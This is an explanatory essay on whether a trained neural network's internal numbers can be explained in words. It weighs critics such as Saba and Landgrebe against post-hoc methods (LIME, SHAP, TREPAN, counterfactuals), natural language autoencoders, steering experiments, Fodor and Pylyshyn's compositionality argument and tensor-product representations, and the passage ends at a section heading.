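# Can a neural network's numbers be explained in words after training?

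## What does the claim say, and what would refute it?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic with a large store of numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers, not a programmer. It starts from more or less arbitrary values, compares the network's outputs on many examples with the outputs the network's builders want, and shifts each number slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. After enough rounds, the network can sort photographs, score loan applications or continue a sentence. The procedure never records a rule or a reason. Some critics hold that once a network exists only as numbers, no later explanation can turn those numbers into a meaningful description in language.

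Engineers call the stored numbers weights. Each weight sets how strongly one value in the calculation affects another, and the weights don't change after training ends. The calculation runs in layers, each working on the results of the one before, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, every layer computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, called an activation. Each position in the list is a unit, or neuron. Activations change with every text, so researchers can examine them to study what a network is doing with a particular text. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, briefly describes the same process, from words to long lists of numbers and back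 to words.

### The claim in print

Browne and Swift (2020) argue in *Semantics and explanation* that researchers must either find a way to extract the semantics they presume to exist in the hidden layers or "concede defeat". They use "semantics" in a fairly modest sense, in which a hidden unit means "whiskers" to the extent that its activity reliably coincides with what English speakers call whiskers. They conclude that research has not yet consistently shown that such meanings exist and can be discovered, but they do not declare the search hopeless.

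Walid Saba, of Northeastern University's Institute for Experiential AI, replied in Communications of the ACM that the right course is to concede. He writes that "no explanation can ever be obtained from NNs" (neural networks), and bases this on an argument about how networks combine their parts. Landgrebe (2022), in *Certifiable AI*, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, arguing that such models "cannot be explained" because the interactions among millions or billions of terms will not fit into a causal model.

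These positions differ more than their wording suggests. A reliable match between hidden units and English concepts would satisfy Browne and Swift. It would not change Saba's mind, since he already accepts that a group of units together usually represents something like a cat's whiskers. Landgrebe could accept the match and still deny that anyone had explained the network, because by "explanation" he means an exact or nearly exact causal understanding of how a given input leads to a given output, such as Maxwell's equations provide for electromagnetic fields. He grants only "interpretation", a text or picture that gives its users a subjective sense of meaning.

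### Why access to the numbers is not enough

Anyone with a neural network's weights can print every number and, given enough time, repeat the whole calculation. The network is still opaque because the numbers have no labels. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes several ways a model can be transparent, two of which are relevant here. A person might be able to step through the entire calculation in a reasonable time, or each part might have an intuitive meaning. For example, one node of a decision tree (a branching series of tests) might represent all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150.

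Landgrebe notes that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and that nobody composed it the way one composes an equation or a syllogism. There is therefore no author's intention that could explain its numbers. The units in a large network also don't each have a single meaning. Browne and Swift cite a unit in an image classifier that responded to cats and foxes, but also to cars.

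One response is to build a model that is interpretable by design, with parts that have readable meanings from the start. The other is post-hoc explanation, which explains a trained network without changing how it works. The critics' claim concerns post-hoc explanation. Lipton sees its appeal because it doesn't reduce predictive performance, but he is wary of both options. A deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be harder to understand than a compact neural network, so choosing a certain type of model doesn't guarantee interpretability. Post-hoc text can also be wrong in ways that are hard to see. Lipton describes a system in which one model learned to choose actions while a second learned to put the strategy into words, using human players' explanations. The resulting text may read well because people supplied the phrasing, yet fail to describe the first model's decisions.

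### Four questions inside one claim

Lipton asks that any assertion about interpretability fix a specific definition. The claim that no explanation can put a network's numbers into words needs that treatment, because it runs together four questions with different answers:

1. Does anything inside the network correspond to a concept that has a name?
2. Can someone produce readable text from what is inside?
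3. Is that text faithful, meaning true of what the network represents or computes, and not merely plausible to a reader?
4. Does the text explain why the network gave the output it gave?

To test whether part of a network reliably corresponds to a named concept, a researcher picks a unit, or a direction (a fixed combination of units), and counts how often it responds when the concept is present and when it is absent, using texts that played no part in the choice. Researchers call a direction that responds to a recognisable property a feature. One well-tested feature is enough to refute the claim that no such correspondence exists. A failed search is much weaker evidence for that claim because, as Browne and Swift concede, combinations of units seem to be as meaningful as single units, and there are endlessly many combinations. Failed searches alone therefore cannot establish the claim, which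 requires an argument from principle.

If the claim means that no text can come out of a network's internal numbers, it is false. Refuting it requires showing that the text depends on the numbers, because a program that prints the same English sentence for every input also produces readable text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The rebuilt activations captured 0.6 to 0.8 of the variation among the originals, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

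Faithfulness is harder to test, because somebody has to know what the network represents without relying on the description being tested. Statements about the input can be checked against the prompt, so a description that mentions a white jacket is wrong if the prompt contains no white jacket. Statements about the network's own processing cannot be checked this way. The Alignment Forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* therefore calls descriptions "plausible" or "implausible". Even when a description mentions dogs and the text is a baking recipe, the post does not call it "false", because the description might still fit the underlying computation. Good evidence can come from networks in which researchers have planted the answer themselves. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that planted answers are the only ground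 truth for hidden objectives, and that a model in ordinary use does not have them.

A text can be true of an internal state and still explain nothing. Šekrst and Geld illustrate this with a model that has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, but only the first tells a reader how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. (They reserve the word "faithful" for text that gets a state's causal role right, which merges the last two questions in the list. The wider sense used here leaves room for a sentence that is accurate and idle.)

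Researchers use interventions to test whether an explanation names a cause. They change an internal state and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Šekrst and Geld cite the Dallas case, from a 2025 experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude Haiku 3.5, in which a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the experimenters suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

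Steering is a common form of intervention in which the experimenter adds a chosen direction to an activation without changing the model's weights. If *h* is the activation and *d* the direction, the model continues its calculation from *h* + α*d*, where α sets the strength. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report on tools for the Qwen language models, explains that a positive α amplifies the feature *d* represents and a negative α suppresses it.

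One clean, successful intervention on a single prompt is enough to refute the view that we can never learn anything true about why a network gave an answer. It doesn't refute Landgrebe's version of the claim, because he wants an account that works reliably from one input to the next.

### One sentence, three checks

A made-up network, small enough to work out by hand, shows how the tests can give different results. It takes short texts as input, half about Texas and half about California, and outputs the state capital. Midway through, one layer computes an activation of only three numbers. For a text about a flight to Dallas, the activation is (4, 2, 1). Suppose someone proposes "this text is about Texas" as a description of that activation.

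The first check is whether the description predicts activations on new texts. Typical activations are (3, 2, 0) for Texan texts and (−1, 0, 2) for Californian ones, so the first number should be above 1 for Texan texts and below 1 for Californian ones. If this is right for nineteen of twenty new texts, the description passes the check.

In the recovery step, a second program has to rebuild the activation from the sentence alone. Given only that the text is about Texas, it outputs the typical activation for such text, (3, 2, 0). The squared distance from the true activation, (4, 2, 1), is 1² + 0² + 1² = 2. A program that ignored the sentence and always output the overall average, (1, 1, 1), would have a squared error of 3² + 1² + 0² = 10. Using the sentence therefore removes 1 − 2/10, or 0.8, of the error. When both errors are averaged over many activations, the same calculation gives the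 fraction of variance explained (FVE). The 0.6 to 0.8 that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report is measured in FVE.

The last check is intervention. If the sentence explains why the network answered "Austin", changing the part of the activation that tracks Texas should change the answer. The experimenter lowers the first number from 4 to −1, its value for California, and leaves the other two unchanged. Two versions of the network that are identical up to this layer could respond differently. In version A, the later layers answer "Austin" whenever the first number is above 1, so the answer changes to "Sacramento". In version B, the later layers ignore the first number and use the second, which rises at the names of Texan cities, so the answer stays "Austin".

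Versions A and B score the same on prediction and recovery, because neither check tests what happens after the layer where the activation sits. The sentence, however, helps explain only A's answer. In B, a number inside the network did track that the text was about Texas, but the answer came from the word "Dallas". Given a text about Texan ranches that mentions no city, A would still answer "Austin" and B would answer "Sacramento". The experimenter also has to keep the change narrow, because replacing all three numbers with Californian ones would flip the answer in both versions and so wouldn't show whether the sentence helps explain it.

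Recovery can also mislead because a false claim in a description need not lower its score. Take the description "this text is about Texas, and the network is guessing the reader's age". If the rebuilding program responds only to the word "Texas", it produces (3, 2, 0) again and the score is still 0.8, even though the claim about the reader's age is false. The description "this text contains a verb" is true but scores zero. Šekrst and Geld base their case on the fact that a sentence can contain enough information to identify a state while misdescribing what the state does.

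Real language models show the same splits. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave features in Google's Gemma 2 models two scores, both based on a list of the twenty tokens that a feature's weights most favour. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on the list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability that the model writes a listed token next. One feature, whose list consists of forms of "primary", had an input score of 0.822 and an output score of 0.000005. It detected the word, but amplifying it did not make the model write about anything primary, and at high strength the text decayed into "school school school". A feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. The inputs that activated it had no apparent connection to hair, but amplifying it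 by a suitable amount produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Few of the thousands of features sampled scored high on both measures. A label based only on inputs may therefore describe accurately when a feature is active and still be a poor guide to its effect on the output.

A change in a model's output after an intervention is weak evidence for a feature's description unless the description implies that change and a random intervention of the same size doesn't produce it. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) examines a feature in a small Qwen model that seemed, from the texts where it was most active, to represent a chatbot's disclaimers about being an AI. Amplifying it should have produced more disclaimers, but the disclaimer rate fell from 87.5% without steering to 0% at the highest strength tested. At half that strength,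 the model replaced the disclaimer with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. Adding a random direction, scaled to disturb the activation equally, cut the variety of the model's vocabulary by a third.

A failed test of a description is no easier to interpret than a successful one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description in which Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit" and rewrote it to be about a mouse. They used a second model to convert both versions back into activations, then steered Claude with the difference. The steering worked about half the time. The planning description may have been wrong in the cases that failed, but they list other possibilities: the plan may matter more at a different layer, it may be spread over several tokens, or the second model may have rebuilt the activation imperfectly.

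## What do explanations drawn from inputs and outputs tell us?

The methods that researchers first called post-hoc explanations mostly feed a network inputs, record the outputs and describe how the outputs depend on the inputs, without examining the network's activations. The results are easy to put into words because an input such as "income" already had a name before training.

### A simpler model as a stand-in

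In the late 1980s and early 1990s, researchers tried to reduce trained networks to lists of IF–THEN rules, a practice they called rule extraction. Browne and Swift note that the term has mostly disappeared, although engineers still train simpler models to imitate large networks and call it knowledge distillation.

TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik developed in the 1990s, produces a decision tree. *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations* (Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. TREPAN has the network label a set of examples, then looks for the test, such as "is income above £35,000?", that best separates the examples the network accepts from those it rejects. It repeats this on each branch. Branches further down contain fewer examples, so TREPAN generates new ones that satisfy the tests so far and has the network label those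 too. It stops when the remaining groups are nearly uniform or the tree reaches a size limit.

Researchers call such a stand-in a surrogate and judge it by its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the network. Its accuracy is the share on which it is correct. If a network misjudges one loan applicant in five, a surrogate that always agrees with it has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 80%. Even perfect fidelity does not show how the network reaches its outputs, since TREPAN cannot distinguish two networks that give the same answers through different internal calculations. Browne and Swift also ask why anyone would use the network if the simpler model captures its decisions.

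The words in the tree are the names of the inputs. Confalonieri and colleagues made the trees easier to follow by adding meaning from an ontology, a formal map of concepts written by people. Their method favoured tests on inputs linked to the ontology's more general concepts. Participants in their user study understood these trees better than ordinary TREPAN trees, and the trees lost little fidelity to the network.

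*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that explains only one prediction at a time. To explain why a classifier put a text in a certain category, LIME makes thousands of copies of the text with random words missing and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum to those outputs, counting copies close to the original more heavily and allowing only a few words to have a weight. In symbols, LIME picks the simple model *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*). *L* measures how far *g* departs from the classifier *f* near the original text, π sets how much each copy counts, and Ω penalises complexity.

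A text classifier may work on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words, but LIME still gives its explanation in words because its designers chose words as the units. The choice of units also limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of image patches can explain why.

They tested LIME on classifiers simple enough that they knew which words mattered, and it found more than 90% of those words. They also call it fairly robust to the randomness of its sampling. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), however, identifies sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

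### Sharing out a loan score

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Applied to a network, they divide the difference between its output for one input and its output for a baseline.

A hypothetical bank uses a neural network to score loan applicants on two inputs, income in tens of thousands of pounds and number of open loans. Whatever happens inside the network, the score always equals income × (5 − open loans), and the bank lends at 10 or above. A typical applicant scores 16, but one applicant scored 6 and wants an explanation.

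| Income | Open loans | Score |
|---|---|---|
| £40,000 (typical) | 1 (typical) | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| £30,000 (applicant's) | 1 (typical) | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| £40,000 (typical) | 3 (applicant's) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| £30,000 (applicant's) | 3 (applicant's) | 3 × 2 = 6 |

The method starts from the typical applicant and switches the inputs to the real applicant's values one at a time. If income switches first, the score drops by 4, from 16 to 12. If income switches second, the score drops by 2, from 8 to 6. The Shapley value of income is the average of these two changes, −3. The loans lower the score by 8 points if they switch first and 6 if they switch second, so their value is −7. The two values add up to −10, the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score. With more inputs, the calculation averages over every possible order. SHAP, a widely used version, also averages over many baseline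 cases instead of one.

A template can turn this into a sentence: "You scored 10 points below a typical applicant; your open loans account for 7 of those points and your income for 3." None of those words come from the network, whose input was just the pair (3, 3), with no labels to mark the first number as income and the second as open loans. If a clerk swapped the two headings in the file the template uses, the score and the Shapley values would stay the same, but the sentence would attribute 7 points to income.

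Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018), in *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning*, built a system of this kind, using LIME scores in place of Shapley values. They trained a network on German credit data and deliberately chose a case where it refused credit that, according to the data, should have been granted. They ran LIME on that refusal, and a template turned the scores into text. The text attributed 40% of the decision to the variable "current account" with the value "in debit". They showed the text to 23 people and a plain table of the same scores to 16 others. Readers of the text rated their own understanding higher, at 4.35 out of 5 against 3.63. They were also better at judging whether the decision had been close, but worse at identifying which variables had counted in the applicant's favour (0.64 against 0.90). With 39 participants and a single decision,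 the study can't settle which format is better, but it does show that readers' ratings of their own understanding can differ from what they actually understood.

### One search, two uses

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. The applicant above would have got the loan with an income of £50,000, or with one open loan instead of three. Which change is smaller depends on how we weigh pounds against loans, so the method needs a distance measure *d*. Given an input *x*, it searches for the *x*′ with the smallest *d*(*x*, *x*′) for which the network outputs a chosen *y*′.

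Browne and Swift point out that researchers had been running the same search since 2014 for a different purpose. When *x* is a photograph, the search often produces an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged to a person but is confidently misclassified by the network. The same optimisation problem therefore seems to produce either explanations or baffling errors, depending on the setting.

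Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions, suggested two differences. Adversarial research used unsuitable distances that spread tiny changes over many inputs, and its images didn't belong to any realistic world. Browne and Swift reject both. Other researchers have fooled networks by changing a single pixel, which is about as concentrated as a change can be, and adversarial images still work after someone prints them and photographs the printout. The remaining difference, they argue, is what the changed numbers mean. "Income" means something to the applicant, and the redness of one pixel doesn't. On this view, a search like this explains something only when the inputs already mean something, and otherwise researchers are back to looking for meaning in the hidden layers. (Saba builds on this argument, as the next section explains.)

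Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, replies that two further properties separate counterfactuals from adversarial examples. The more important is that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly. Suppose an image classifier never makes a mistake. It has no adversarial examples, but a search starting from a picture of a 3 can still find a similar-looking 9, which is a good counterfactual. The other property is how much it matters that the changed input is close to the original. An adversarial example still works if a smaller change would also have worked, but a counterfactual that isn't the closest may include irrelevant changes, which then appear to be causes.

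Freiesleben also gives a loan example that counts against Browne and Swift. A bank's model has learned that people with more pets tend to repay, so an applicant claims two more pets than she has and gets the loan. The change is an attack even though "number of pets" is as meaningful as "income".

Freiesleben seems to be right about the definition, though his main test needs a true label. He admits that true labels are often expensive or unknown, and Browne and Swift observe that a loan decision has no independent truth to check against, because the decision itself determines who gets the loan. His reply also doesn't refute their point about language. When a search turns a picture of a 6 into a 5, a person still has to look at the two images and say that the lower-left line is gone.

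### What an attribution score leaves out

SHAP and LIME are feature attribution methods, which give each input a score for its part in the output. ("Feature" here means an input, such as income, not a direction in activation space.) *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of these methods, using the scores to predict what would happen if an input changed can be no better than guessing.

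Their theorem covers methods with two properties. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and its baseline average, as −3 and −7 did above. Linearity means that if a model only adds up separate contributions from its inputs, each input gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to each input along a path from the baseline.

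Suppose, for example, that income is a model's only input, the typical applicant at £40,000 scores 16, and the real applicant at £30,000 scores 6. Completeness requires an attribution of −10, however the score varies between those incomes. In one model, the score climbs steadily with income. In another, it falls slightly as income passes £30,000 and climbs only later. A small pay rise would raise the applicant's score in the first model and lower it in the second, but the attribution is the same in both.

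The theorem generalises this under two assumptions. The input must be able to vary around its current value, with some of the baseline data lying outside the range that interests the user. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to include both kinds of curve, as ordinary neural networks are. The user then relies on the attribution to decide between two hypotheses, say that the score rises with income near £30,000 or that it falls. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the second hypothesis when it is true, and specificity is the chance of keeping the first when it is true, each taken for the least favourable model. Under these assumptions, specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity, a bound that a coin toss already reaches with both at 0.5.

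This is a worst-case result, so the methods might do better on the networks that training produces in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used the methods to infer whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. Such inferences can affect real decisions. A study of cancer trials, for example, took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival, but values near zero don't imply this in general.

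The theorem still allows some explanations from inputs and outputs. Most attribution methods are correct for linear models, and the gradient (the output's rate of change at the current input) is reliable for small enough changes. Anyone with a precise question can also query the network repeatedly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten watermark pixels on an X-ray and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, roughly 20,000 queries would detect over 90% of cases where the watermark matters, with no false alarms. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) separately proves that standard attributions fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs, but shows that scoring inputs in groups can avoid the problem.

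### Can people use them to find faults?

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a classifier they had deliberately trained badly. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. These included two mistakes, a husky in snow labelled a wolf and a wolf without snow labelled a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same ten images with LIME's explanations, which showed the parts of the image behind each prediction. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

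This is good evidence that attribution can expose a crude fault that a person would recognise on sight. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the study had no comparison group that looked at the images twice without explanations, and LIME's inventors ran the study on a fault they had planted. The result doesn't contradict the poor image results of Bilodeau and colleagues, who scored single pixels and asked about small changes, while the students saw whole patches and only had to notice that the background mattered.

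*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) describes a surge of new methods of this kind since 2017 and wide adoption in industry. It also lists criticisms made as recently as 2025, including proofs that finding explanations both simple and exactly faithful is computationally intractable for most non-trivial models. Oh defends the methods as approximations that can suggest hypotheses for scientists to test, but explicitly excludes generative models, which include chatbots, from this defence.

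### When the inputs are already words

A language model seems to meet Browne and Swift's condition from the start. Marking the important words in its input can be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Highlighting words revealed the fault because the fault was the classifier's reliance on particular words.

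But an explanation of this kind has to point at specific tokens, and Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) note in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* that this limits how abstract it can be. An explanation in ordinary English can use any concept, but Madsen and colleagues warn that this freedom may make it less faithful to the model's behaviour.

Highlighting input tokens can miss how a model reached its answer. On the Dallas question from the previous section, one model might get to "Austin" by first identifying the state as Texas, while a second has memorised the answer to that exact question. An attribution method could mark "Dallas" and "capital" for both models, but it couldn't mark "Texas" for either because the word isn't in the prompt. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" wouldn't distinguish the models either if the second had memorised that answer too.

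Browne and Swift propose stating the counterfactual in terms of hidden units instead of inputs. In their invented example, a network classifies an image as a building because a unit that responds to hubcaps has an activation of 0.32, and it would have classified the image as a car if the activation had been 0.87. Swapping Texas for California inside Claude Haiku 3.5 was a counterfactual of this kind, and researchers first had to find a feature they could call "Texas".

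## Is there a proof that a network's numbers cannot be put into words?

Walid Saba uses the same hubcap unit to argue that the search for meaning in hidden units must fail. His article in Communications of the ACM ends its argument with "QED", as a mathematical proof would. In outline:

1. There is no explanation without semantics.
2. There is no semantics without invertible compositionality.
3. Composition in deep neural networks is irreversible.
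4. Therefore, nobody can explain a deep neural network.

Composition means building a whole from parts, such as a sentence from words. It is invertible if someone can recover the parts from the whole. Saba credits the link between explanation and semantics to Browne and Swift, and both claims about composition to a 1988 paper by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument can fail only if a premise is false.

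Invertibility matters to Saba because he sees explanation as "inference in reverse", which starts from the output and works back through the steps that led to it. He argues that a symbolic program's syntactic structure shows how the parts fit together, whereas a network adds the parts into a sum from which they can't be recovered.

### The neuron with an output of 0.87

Saba simplifies Browne and Swift's neuron so that it has only two inputs. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Many combinations of inputs and weights give an output of 0.87. Here are three made-up ones:

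| Input 1 | Weight 1 | Input 2 | Weight 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.5 | 0.50 + 0.37 = 0.87 |
| 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 + 0.27 = 0.87 |
| 1.87 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.87 − 1.00 = 0.87 |

There are infinitely many possible decompositions. Saba concludes that decomposition is "undecidable" and that nobody can get meaningful semantics from any neuron or group of neurons.

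The arithmetic is right, but it applies only to someone who knows nothing except the output. Researchers who have the network also have its weights, and they can save every activation during a run. If the saved values are those in the top row, the two inputs contributed 0.50 and 0.37, even though other values would have produced the same total. The researchers also know that the output would have been 0.50 if the second input had been zero. The same method works for the units that supplied those inputs, and so on back to the tokens.

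"Undecidable" is also the wrong word. In the theory of computation, a problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every instance of it correctly. A total that could have come from different sums is ambiguous, and symbolic programs produce such totals too. A spreadsheet cell containing 12 may have come from 7 + 5 or 10 + 2, and nobody can tell which without the formula.

Saba's symbolic programs can be reversed because they keep a record of this kind. In *When Colorless Green DNNs Sleep Furiously in an Unexplainable Fantasy*, also in Communications of the ACM, he writes that they maintain a "semantic map" of the computation, such as a syntax tree or a computation graph. But the usual software for training neural networks also builds a computation graph, to work out how much each weight contributed to the error. That graph lacks only the semantics, because its nodes have no names.

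Saba's case is stronger when someone has an activation but no record of the rest of the run. Suppose we know that a neuron's weights are 1.0 and 0.5 but don't know its inputs. An output of 0.87 could come from inputs of 0.5 and 0.74, or from 0.87 and 0. But a layer has many neurons, and if another one takes the same two inputs with weights of 0.5 and 1.0 and outputs 0.99, only 0.5 and 0.74 fit both outputs. If its weights had been 2.0 and 1.0, its output would have been twice the first neuron's and added no information. ReLU also discards information, because it turns every negative sum into zero. Irreversibility is therefore not a general property of networks, since the amount of information a layer preserves depends on its weights and its input.

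The complete record still isn't in words. It wouldn't show that an input tracks wheels or chrome, and Saba is right that the number 0.87 doesn't refer to anything a person would recognise. But the record contains all the parts and lacks only their names, which researchers can look for by experiment.

### What Fodor and Pylyshyn argued

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) is about the human mind, not about how to explain machines. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended what they called the Classical view, that thinking is the manipulation of symbols structured like sentences. Their opponents, the connectionists, modelled thought as activity in networks of simple units.

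They compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A&B" that excites a node labelled "A". The Classical machine has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P&Q" appears on the tape, the machine writes "P". "A" is literally part of "A&B" on the tape, but the network's "A&B" node has no meaningful parts, whatever its label looks like. The tape machine's rule also covers "A&B&C", while the network needs another node and another connection, which it isn't guaranteed to have.

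Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that people don't have gaps like this. For example, anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They call this property systematicity and conclude that the mind cannot be a connectionist network at the level of thoughts, though it may be one at the level of brain cells.

Their argument relies on compositionality, but they never require it to be invertible when they set out the dispute and make the case for symbols. They require that the meaning of a complex expression depend on the meanings of its parts and on how those parts are arranged. It doesn't follow that the whole determines the parts. One of their own examples shows this. Something is a brown cow if and only if it is brown and a cow, so the set of brown cows depends on the set of brown things and the set of cows. But a person who had only the set of brown cows could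 not work out which other things are brown. Likewise, "2 + 2" and "3 + 1" are both meaningful, even though they have the same value and that value doesn't determine which numbers were added.

Fodor and Pylyshyn come closest to Saba's premise when they require parts to be literally present in the whole. For example, anyone who has the written phrase "brown cow" can read off the word "brown". They use this requirement to explain systematicity, not to decide whether a state has meaning. They grant that a network's states can have meaning, and point out that connectionists always say what their nodes represent. They also discuss networks that spread a concept over many fine-grained features. These features "need not correspond to English words", they write, but are otherwise much like the ones lexicographers use to define words. All of this is closer to Browne and Swift's hope than to Saba's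 conclusion.

They also observe that the labels on a network's nodes play no role in how it operates. Renaming every node would change nothing, just as the bank's network ran as before when a clerk swapped the headings for income and loans. A label is therefore a claim about a node, and a network's good performance is no evidence that the claim is true.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also accept that engineers can build a Classical machine out of a network. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) summarises the dilemma this creates for connectionists, then disputes the argument behind it. A network that only associates unstructured representations cannot account for much of thought, while one that processes structured representations merely implements a symbol system and adds nothing to psychology. The second possibility would help someone who wants to describe a trained network in words,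 because they could describe it in terms of the system's symbols.

Chater and Oaksford (1990) answered the 1988 criticism in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, although Saba writes that it "has never been answered". They objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn had assumed connectionists avoid structured representations, when many connectionists had already tried to build them.

### Putting lists of numbers together and taking them apart

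One of the best-known attempts is the tensor product method of the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. It represents a structure by binding each filler, such as John, to a role, such as the one who loves. With suitable roles, the original structure can be recovered exactly.

Suppose John is the list (1, 2) and Mary is (3, 1). The role of lover is (0.6, 0.8) and the role of loved is (0.8, −0.6). The two roles are orthogonal, which means that multiplying them position by position and adding the results gives zero: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0. Each role also has length 1, because its squares, 0.36 and 0.64, add up to 1. To bind a filler to a role, multiply every number in the filler by every number in the role. That gives a grid of four numbers for each binding, and the representation of "John loves Mary" is the sum of the two grids:

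| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Mary as loved | 2.4 | −1.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| "John loves Mary" | 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

We can find the lover by multiplying each row of the last grid by the lover role and adding the products. The top row gives 3 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 1 and the bottom row gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), which is John. Doing the same with the loved role gives (3, 1), which is Mary. In general, if fillers *f*₁, *f*₂, … are bound to roles *r*₁, *r*₂, …, the whole is *S* = Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ, and multiplying *S* by a role *r*ⱼ gives exactly *f*ⱼ, because every other binding cancels. "Mary loves John" has a different grid, with top row (2.6, 1.8) and bottom row (2.2, −0.4).

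Suppose a network just adds the two fillers. John plus Mary and Mary plus John are both (4, 3), so the sum can't show who loves whom. If Bill is (4, 1) and Sally is (0, 2), their sum is also (4, 3), so even someone with a full list of people and their numbers couldn't tell which pair was added. Saba's description of composition fits this network, but not the one that binds fillers to roles.

The tensor product method becomes ambiguous again when two fillers share a role. In "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", John and Bill both fill the role of the one who acts, so asking for that role returns John plus Bill, (5, 3). Fodor and Pylyshyn raised this problem against a related proposal that used features such as "John-agent" and "Mary-patient". A set of those features cannot distinguish that sentence from "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally". Giving every position its own role can avoid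 the problem, but exact recovery of ten fillers then requires role lists at least ten numbers long.

The result probably wouldn't satisfy Fodor and Pylyshyn either, since John's list isn't literally part of the grid in the way that "John" is part of a written sentence. Their demand differs from Saba's, because parts can be recoverable without being literally present. But the method doesn't supply words. It recovered the numbers 1 and 2, which meant John only because the example said so at the start.

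Nobody chooses the roles or writes down the fillers in a trained language model, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether it does anything similar. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (Boleda, 2025) reviews research on the internals of language models and concludes that they encode a substantial part of their knowledge of grammar and word forms in a nearly discrete way, and that they move between this symbol-like mode and a more graded one as needed. This is evidence against Saba's view that a network's representations are only ever continuous and correlative, but it doesn't support tensor products in particular, because a model could have a nearly discrete code for plural nouns and still represent who loves whom in a quite different way.

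The Texas experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5 gives a more direct reason to think that some parts remain separable. The model's new answer, "Sacramento", was still a state capital, so changing the state had left the request for a capital intact. We would not expect this if the model had blended the two beyond recovery. The experiment covers only one kind of question, and it doesn't show how much of the model's other processing can be separated as cleanly.

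### A weaker claim about approximation

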